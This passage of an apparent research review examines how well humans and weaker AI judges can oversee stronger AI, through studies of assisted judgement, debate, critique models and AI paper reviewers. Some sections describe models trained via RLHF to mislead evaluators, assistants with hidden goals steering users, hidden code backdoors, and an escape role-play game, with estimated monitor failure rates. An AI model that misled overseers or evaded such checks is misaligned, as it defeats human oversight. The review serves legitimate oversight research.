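The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 33%. These figures don't prove that asking questions protects understanding, because people chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, and the 86% comes from only two people, which is far too few to rely on. Still, those two, who generated code and then asked about it, worked in much the same way as the four who only generated it, and took just a few minutes longer. A manager who saw only the finished code could not have told the two groups apart.

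The quiz came right after the task, so it couldn't measure what people would remember a month later or whether they would catch up with practice. Participants used a chat assistant, so they at least had to think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they need less input. *Beyond the Prompt* and other studies have begun to look at agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

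Similar results exist outside programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments on learning have repeatedly found that people perform better while using AI, but that their later performance without it stays flat or falls. The outcome depended a good deal on how people interacted with the AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do data science with it but not once it was taken away.

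Oversight becomes difficult when the overseer has a question that the work itself doesn't answer. For example, a code reviewer may want to know what a new function does if a record is missing while another part of the program is waiting for it. An author who knows the library can explain, or can admit to not having thought of it. But if the author gave the task to AI, they may have to ask the AI, and the reviewer then gets an answer that neither of them can judge. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension meaningless. That is too strong when a bounded check can answer the question, but much more plausible for questions of design and omission, where the reviewer depends on what the author knows.

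### AI alone against physicians, and scientists' own estimates

A study of medical diagnosis suggests how far AI can outperform unassisted professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% of them right.

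The physicians were generalists, and hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, so the gap between the AI and the relevant experts is probably smaller. The simulation also did not show what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

MAI-DxO worked alone, so the study did not measure what a physician can do with AI or whether a physician can check the system. A test may confirm a rare disease once the system has named it, but the system was wrong on about one in six of the hard cases, and a supervising physician would have to notice which ones. The physicians' own score of 36% doesn't measure how often they would catch these errors.

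The best recent figures on time saved in science are scientists' own estimates. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into more research. METR's first trial showed why such estimates can't be treated as measurements, and most of the researchers behind the survey work at Google, which sells AI. The scientists' answers about what happened next may be more reliable, since they don't require imagining a week without AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

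Scientists who use AI face the volume problem as both producers and overseers, because AI helps them generate hypotheses faster than they can run the experiments. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. They may also have checked answers to the other two thirds in the laboratory or against a paper, which would leave no trace in the chat.

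### Whether anyone else can check the work

Almost all these studies measure what happens to the person who uses AI. Becker and colleagues, for example, counted the time developers spent before and after review, but not the time reviewers spent. They noticed that developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for a task of the same expected length. The quality of the pull requests looked similar and developers spent about as long on revisions, so reviewers may have had more to read for the same result.

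A few studies examine situations closer to an overseer's. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI, and which found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. Reviewing code is different because a maintainer can run the program and work on it for hours, while a reviewer may have minutes to decide whether to accept it. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a team lead scored whether other engineers at the company could easily understand the code that developers had submitted. This score addresses reviewability directly, but it is one experienced person's opinion rather than a test of whether the other engineers understood the code.

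*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a way to find out what developers could tell a reviewer about code they produced with AI. Ten experienced developers worked on an unfamiliar application with the same AI agent, and researchers interviewed them after each task, even if they had not finished it. The researchers could then compare each explanation with the code. Because every developer had the agent, the study can't show whether people who wrote the code themselves would have explained it better.

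Trials also tend to leave out work that people could not have done without AI, since there is no unassisted time to compare it with. Such work seems to be common. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach. These are again self-reports, but if they are accurate, some authors now submit work in areas where they have never had to judge quality, and their usual reviewers may know no more than they do.

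To test directly whether unassisted people can oversee AI-assisted work, a trial could add a second group of participants as reviewers. Some people would do a set of tasks with AI and others without, and the reviewers would judge the results without knowing who had used AI. If the researchers planted faults or had experts find them beforehand, they could measure how long the reviewers took, how many faults they missed and whether talking to the author helped. They could then give half of the reviewers AI as well.

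## Experiments on human judges with and without AI help

An experiment on assisted judgement needs to measure how often people judge correctly alone, how often they do so with AI help, and how often the AI is right by itself. The third measurement is easy to overlook, but it matters because a judge who accepts everything the AI says will be exactly as accurate as the AI. If people alone are right 55% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time, blind acceptance raises people's accuracy by 20 points even though they catch none of the AI's errors.

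Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. To achieve it, the person has to overrule the AI sometimes and be right more often than wrong when they do. The main obstacle is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong. People can also under-rely by rejecting good advice.

One explanation for most of the results so far is that AI help improves judgement when the judge can check it, for example by looking up a quotation in its source, but does little to expose the AI's mistakes when the judge has to take it on trust. This explanation fits some of the experiments much better than others.

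### Chatting with an unreliable model

The 2022 sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues was an early success. On the exam questions, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% when they could chat with the model. The model alone scored between 57.2% and 65.6%, depending on the prompt. On the story questions, with five minutes for each, participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model. The model alone scored at most 66.9%.

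Participants found their own ways to check the model. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the text for the passage. The exam questions had no accompanying text to search, so they asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. Searching the text seems to have worked better, judging by how closely participants' confidence matched their accuracy. With the model's help, they averaged 75% confidence and 77% accuracy on the stories, but 80% confidence and 75% accuracy on the exam questions, where they had been slightly underconfident without it. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which of their methods worked, but real overseers rarely get that feedback.

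In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. The researchers suspect that participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Participants may also simply have talked to the model for longer when the questions were hard.

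A rough calculation shows that participants could have come close to the assisted score with this simple strategy, without spotting any of the model's errors. Each exam question had four options, so someone who knows 43 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 57 will get about 14 of those right, for a total of 57%, which is what people scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer on the 57 questions they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of them, they get about 33 of those right, for a total of about 76%, almost exactly the assisted score. These assumptions are generous, because questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too.

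The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve, because once a model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing by answering some of the questions. Recchia and colleagues accept that this explanation doesn't cover the stories, which tested reading rather than knowledge and gave participants a text to check against.

### Critiques and debates

A judge can ask an AI to find faults in an answer instead of asking it for one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write such critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues developed the idea at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in code.

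The human judges came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years, and they spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code, which they could run. They wrote some critiques from scratch and began others from a draft by CriticGPT. Contractors then compared critiques by people, by the AI and by the two together, without knowing who had written each one. The study scored the critiques rather than final verdicts, so it has no accuracy rates to compare with those of Bowman and colleagues.

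CriticGPT alone caught many more planted bugs than contractors alone. Contractors who had its help wrote more complete critiques than unassisted contractors, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The assisted contractors' critiques did contain fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unassisted contractors.

This is what we would expect if people can use only the help they can check. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of code, so a programmer could check the complaint against the code. Contractors mostly kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. To add a bug that CriticGPT had missed, a contractor had to find it without help. McAleese and colleagues think unassisted contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved.

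The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had already rated as flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic clearly helped find bad answers, but comparing these figures is not a fair test of how much it improved contractors' judgement, because it had selected the suspicious answers in the first group and some contractors may have believed false complaints. The code samples were also short and had none of the links between files that make real reviews difficult.

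Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Julian Michael and colleagues tested it with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), as did Akbir Khan and colleagues in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Much of this research uses questions about short stories that the judges have not read. As Recchia and colleagues recount, both studies found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, or "consultant", who argued for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result, but were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. A plausible reason is that a debater, unlike a consultant, has an incentive to point out the weak spot in the opponent's case, which the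 judge can then examine.

The comparison gives debate an advantage, however, because the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore score 50%. A modern AI that chooses its own answer is usually right, so always agreeing with it is a much harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which any such procedure had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model. Some researchers have since tested debate with weak AI models as judges instead of humans.

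### Wrong answers that convince people

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, even when they are wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. Thirty-five freelancers were given a story, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on inputs of their choice. The answers and programs came from small models,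 some before RLHF and some after it.

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but people approved more of their errors afterward. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one story experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In the first story experiment, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

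The students could test the programs, but their tests covered very little. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, usually with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. The resulting programs often passed all the students' tests but failed on other inputs. They were also harder to read, so the students relied even more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

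In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind the study and attribute much of the result to major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

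Given their criticism, the study is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading. It is better evidence about the judges, because they read and approved those answers, whatever was wrong with the training. Even before the training, they approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. But everyone who judged the stories saw the model's argument, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without it.

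### Evidence instead of verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for a way to combine people and AI that works better than either alone. Human judges decided whether a sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate. The dataset contained 1,918 such sentences, with reliable labels from careful human raters. The judges were members of the public recruited through the platform Prolific, and they could research the sentences online.

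The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. For example, if 30 of 50 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

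In the first round, 475 people judged sentences without AI help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of the several people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and the human majority's verdict on the remaining 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority there gave about 30 more correct verdicts, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

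This method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and if people don't struggle with the same sentences as much as the AI does. Both were true here. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which inflates the gain a little, although a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone. The people never see the AI's answer, so they don't have to resist a persuasive AI. But they also never check the other 85% of its verdicts, so they can't catch the errors it makes with confidence.

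Next, the researchers tested which kind of AI help would make people more accurate on the uncertain sentences. They used ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, clearly raised accuracy. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help.

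To see why, Jain and colleagues separated the sentences that the AI had judged correctly from those it had judged wrongly. When the AI was right, unassisted people scored 71.3%, people with quotations 79.3%, and people who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict 86%. When the AI was wrong, people with quotations scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for unassisted people. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict as well did significantly worse than people without help. The fullest help was therefore the most useful when the AI was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong, and overall it brought no clear gain. (The two unassisted scores imply an average nearer 67% than the reported 69.3%, so one of these figures is probably slightly off.)

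Showing raters only the AI's verdict did no significant harm. Harm appeared when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, which can make it more convincing without making it much easier to check. Quotations are easier to check because a rater can find them in the source and read the text around them. They may also be sound even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, and a rater who hasn't seen that conclusion is freer to reach a different one. Raters relied too much on the AI despite repeated on-screen warnings that its material could mislead and a label describing its rating as a prediction that might be wrong.

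But being able to check the help was not enough. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, and neither did a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. Selecting the relevant passages seems to have been the part of the work worth giving to the AI.

In a larger run, the majority verdict of people given quotations was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using verdicts from unassisted people. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the unassisted verdicts were from the first round and people from earlier rounds could take part again.

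By the final round, practice had raised individual unassisted accuracy on the whole set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped these more experienced people, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence score made them less accurate than they were working alone. A tool that helps beginners may therefore make experienced overseers less accurate.

### Research that confirms the AI's answer

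The two new experiments by Recchia and colleagues used an AI that was right three times out of four. Participants knew it was usually but not always right, which is roughly the position of anyone who checks a capable system's work.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then chatted with an OpenAI model and could change their answers. They spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat.

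Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the chat. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when the researchers asked it directly. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73% against 69%). It did help on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the correct answer during the chat. In another 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. The other 12 included slips and conversations that yielded nothing useful. So people caught or worked around the model's error by questioning it in about a fifth of the 192 cases. Recchia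 and colleagues point out that this method would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent.

The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check GPT-4's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial answer, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They could not use generative AI for this research. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them verify its answer.

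People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, in which participants earned $15 for each correct answer. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group beat it, even after twenty minutes of research.

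Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One of their Lojban questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose which of two sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", and GPT-4 explained those words before discussing the verb. A participant could look up the opening, find that GPT-4 had translated it correctly and feel reassured, even though the answer depended on the verb.

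This experiment is evidence against the idea that help works whenever the judge can check it. Participants had the time and the tools, and many were paid to be right, yet they did no better than if they had simply accepted the AI's answer. Checking seems to help only when it addresses the point on which the answer depends. The AI-written lists of questions were meant to direct people to such points, but subject experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

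Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, seeing the answers may have pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own 75%, which would help weak judges and hold back strong ones.

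The three studies that measured accuracy with and without help compare as follows:

| Study and task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 75% | 66% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed stories | 49% | 77% | 67% |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences, with quotations | 69% | 73% | 61% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 55% | 71% | 75% |
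| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 73–74% | 75% |

People with AI help beat the AI in the first three rows, where they could contribute knowledge it lacked, what they found by searching a text, or better judgement on the sentences it found hard. They could contribute very little in the chat experiment, since 55% is close to guessing between two options. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found the same tendency. The combination of person and AI usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

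As AI improves, people will be better overall at fewer tasks. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI judgments worked better than using either alone, even though their AI was much better than people on average. The combination helped only because they could identify the minority of sentences where the AI was not much better.

### Reviewers in their usual work

Most of these judges were answering questions set by a researcher, but in late 2024 Meta ran randomised trials on its engineers' actual code reviews. The tool read a reviewer's comment and generated a patch, a small code change to fix the problem. It was meant to save work for the engineer who wrote the code, but reviewers could see the patches too. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* that changes spent 5.5% longer in review and that reviewers spent 6.7%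 more time looking at each change.

Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patch before approving anything. In a second trial, Meta hid the patches from reviewers unless they clicked to open them, and the delay disappeared. Authors used the patches about as often as before, for roughly one in ten of the comments that called for a code change. Maddila and colleagues measured time but not accuracy, so nobody knows whether the extra checking caught any errors. The trials do show that checkable help still takes time to check, and that a tool meant for authors can use up reviewers' limited capacity.

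More recent studies suggest that AI findings also change what reviewers decide. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers at a company examined AI-generated video advertisements. A majority of the reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when an AI's findings were on screen. When the researchers hid the findings for the same advertisements, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them.

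The AI may have pointed out real faults that tired reviewers overlooked, and one reviewer's attention did fade without it. Reviewers may also have accepted false findings, and accepting one took a single click. These explanations can't be told apart without an independent record of which products were wrong. Comparing a majority in one condition with an average in the other also makes the size of the difference uncertain.

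A very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) hints that giving reviewers the same AI advice makes their ratings more alike. Four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the effect is real, a journal that gives all its reviewers the same AI critique would get less independent information from each extra reviewer, even if the critique were good.

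### Warnings from a second AI

An AI system may also try to steer the person overseeing it. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made everyday decisions, such as which candidate to hire, in conversation with an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests. In half of the study's conditions, a second AI read the conversation and could warn the person privately but not block anything.

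The assistants with a hidden goal achieved it in about two thirds of cases without warnings and in fewer than a third with them, even though the second AI was a weaker model than the assistant. The study had no group that decided without any AI, so it can't show whether people with both systems did better than they would have alone.

Participants could check the second AI's warnings against the relevant facts, such as the candidates' profiles. Many may have just trusted the warnings, since they rated the second AI as trustworthy and fairly reliable. Trust worked reasonably well here because the warnings were usually right. When the assistant was honest, though, the warnings made people somewhat less likely to take its good advice. In the hiring decision, for example, the second AI too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer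 the choice.

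## Experiments with AI models as judges and reviewers

Experiments on human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers replace the person with an AI model that is weaker than the one it checks. A model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, and researchers can repeat the experiment with one thing changed. They can also vary the capability gap by pairing the same judge with a slightly stronger model and then with a much stronger one.

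These experiments leave out many factors that affect human oversight, such as tiredness and the chance to question the author. A model judge was also trained on much the same text as the model it judges, so the two may share mistakes that a person would notice. The experiments are better at showing what oversight depends on than at predicting how often a human overseer will fail.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

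Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game. One player, the overseer, tries to catch or stop something, and the other tries to get past. They had language models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is O and its opponent's is S, the overseer's chance of winning is

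p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower than its opponent wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To see how that skill depends on general ability, Engels and colleagues compared them with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill to stay flat while a model's general ability is too low to play the game at all, then rise steadily, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy roughly fit this pattern.

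They then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- Mafia is a party game in which a group tries to identify a hidden opponent.
- In Debate, an AI model takes the place of the human judge.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- Wargames is a role-played story in which an AI tries to escape its company's control.

As models' general ability rose, they improved faster as overseers than as opponents in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but the reverse was true in Backdoor Code. There, stronger models produced more hidden flaws that worked, although they were no better at keeping those flaws from being noticed.

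From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points above it in general ability. The estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. If general ability translated directly into skill for both sides, the plain Elo formula would give 9.1%, only slightly below the estimates for Backdoor Code and Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

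The estimates for a 400-point gap, however, come from extending the fitted lines and assuming no plateau, because the 14 models in the study span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The exact percentages are therefore much less reliable than the finding that the odds depend heavily on the task.

### Chains of overseers

The estimates already include a possible remedy called nested oversight, in which a trusted overseer checks a system slightly stronger than itself. If the check succeeds, that system becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on up to the system that people want to oversee. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

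Suppose the overseer in a game has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer wins half the time. If that gap is split into two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. If the opponent is 800 points more capable, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while four steps of 200 points all succeed 33% of the time.

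The chain helps a lot in this example, but success still falls from 58% to 33% as the overseen system gets stronger. A bigger gap requires either bigger steps, which are harder, or more steps, each of which can fail. Chains can also lower the success rate. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when neither role has an advantage. In that case, an overseer facing a 400-point gap wins 9.1% of the time in one step. Two steps of 200 points would each succeed 24% of the time, but both would succeed less than 6% of the time.

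They also warn that the steps may depend on one another, so simple multiplication could give a figure that is too high or too low.

### Debate with weak AI judges

Engels and colleagues measured who won, but did not compare debate with simpler ways of helping a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made that comparison. A strong model answered a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, in a separate role as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model read all of this and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge read the same answer and a one-sided argument for it, with no critic.

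The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer can mark. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer, so the critic could only help it evaluate them. In the human debate experiments with stories, by contrast, the judges had not read the stories. Nobody here had to defend an assigned answer either, which removes an advantage that debate had in the human experiments.

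They scored judges on recognising correct answers and on recognising wrong ones, then averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. They also examined how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
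| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it was much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, able to solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself compared with 62.5%. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so the size of the gain depends partly on the prompt's wording.

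Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In both pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also did less checking once it had a critic to read, so the experiment can't show which condition mattered more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, which could also explain their success, and five pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

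In the successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Giving the judge two independent advocates instead of an advocate and a critic did not close the gap, at least on the programming tasks.

The judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score, so an overseer who adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. People's accuracy likewise tended towards that of the AI advising them. A separate judge would be more useful if the critic were trying to mislead, but the experiment did not test this because the critics argued for their own view.

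### What applies to human judges

The two conditions for useful debate very probably apply to people too. A critic that can't tell right from wrong any better than the judge is little help to anyone. The online research experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that willingness to check is not enough if the checks miss the decisive point. Chains of oversight that include people also depend on every link. If a manager relies on an AI reviewer to approve an AI agent's work, oversight fails if either link fails.

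In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so oversight gets easier if both sides improve together. This is the most encouraging result, but it doesn't apply to unassisted overseers. They don't improve with each new generation of models, while the producer does, so the gap between them widens. Assisted overseers may improve as their tools do, but only if they can use what the tools find.

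The failure rates from these experiments don't apply to people either. People have no Chatbot Arena rating, and their skill varies too much between subjects for a single score to capture. An auditor may also know that a client lost its biggest customer last month, a fact missing from the accounts given to a model judge.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

AI can also help the overseer instead of replacing them. Its value then depends on whether its findings are correct and important, and whether the overseer would have missed them.

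In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists examine reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The reviews came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could read the manuscript, the supplementary files and the code, and search the web. The scientists rated 2,960 criticisms in their own fields, judging whether each was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

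GPT-5.2 was the best AI reviewer. On average, 60.0% of its criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper and 36.2% for the one they rated worst. But only 82% to 86% of the three AI models' criticisms were correct, compared with about 92% of the best human reviewers' criticisms.

Comparing percentages favours the AI, because the researchers told it to list at most five significant problems, whereas the human reviewers listed as many points as they liked, including small ones. The scientists gave full marks to 544 of the best human reviewers' criticisms and 259 of GPT-5.2's, so an author would get about twice as many fully useful comments from the best human reviewer. The scientists could also see on the form which reviews came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings. All the papers eventually appeared in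 these journals, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that the journal ought to reject.

AI reviewers were most useful for laborious checks, such as reading submitted code, testing statistical assumptions and finding inconsistencies between sections. One scientist was impressed that an AI had compared a paper's equations with its code, and reported seldom doing so because it took too long. The scientist could have made the comparison with enough time, so the AI helped with the volume of work as much as with its difficulty.

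The models' most common weakness was a lack of knowledge about what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The detail was missing, but laboratories at CERN normally keep it internal. Models also sometimes reported that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air quality paper for not correcting a known bias, although eight lines of the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

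The scientists took about four hours per paper to rate all the reviews. An editor would not need to rate every comment so formally, but would still need to know the field well enough to identify the 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms that were wrong.

Adding more AI reviewers brings less variety than adding more people. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, with the two criticisms in each pair coming from different reviewers. Both made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from human reviewers. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as a second human did (26%). Roughly a quarter of the AI's points were ones no human raised, and most of those were correct. One AI reviewer therefore adds something to a group of human reviewers, but three AI reviewers together still raised less than half of a human reviewer's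 points.

### AI reviewers of code

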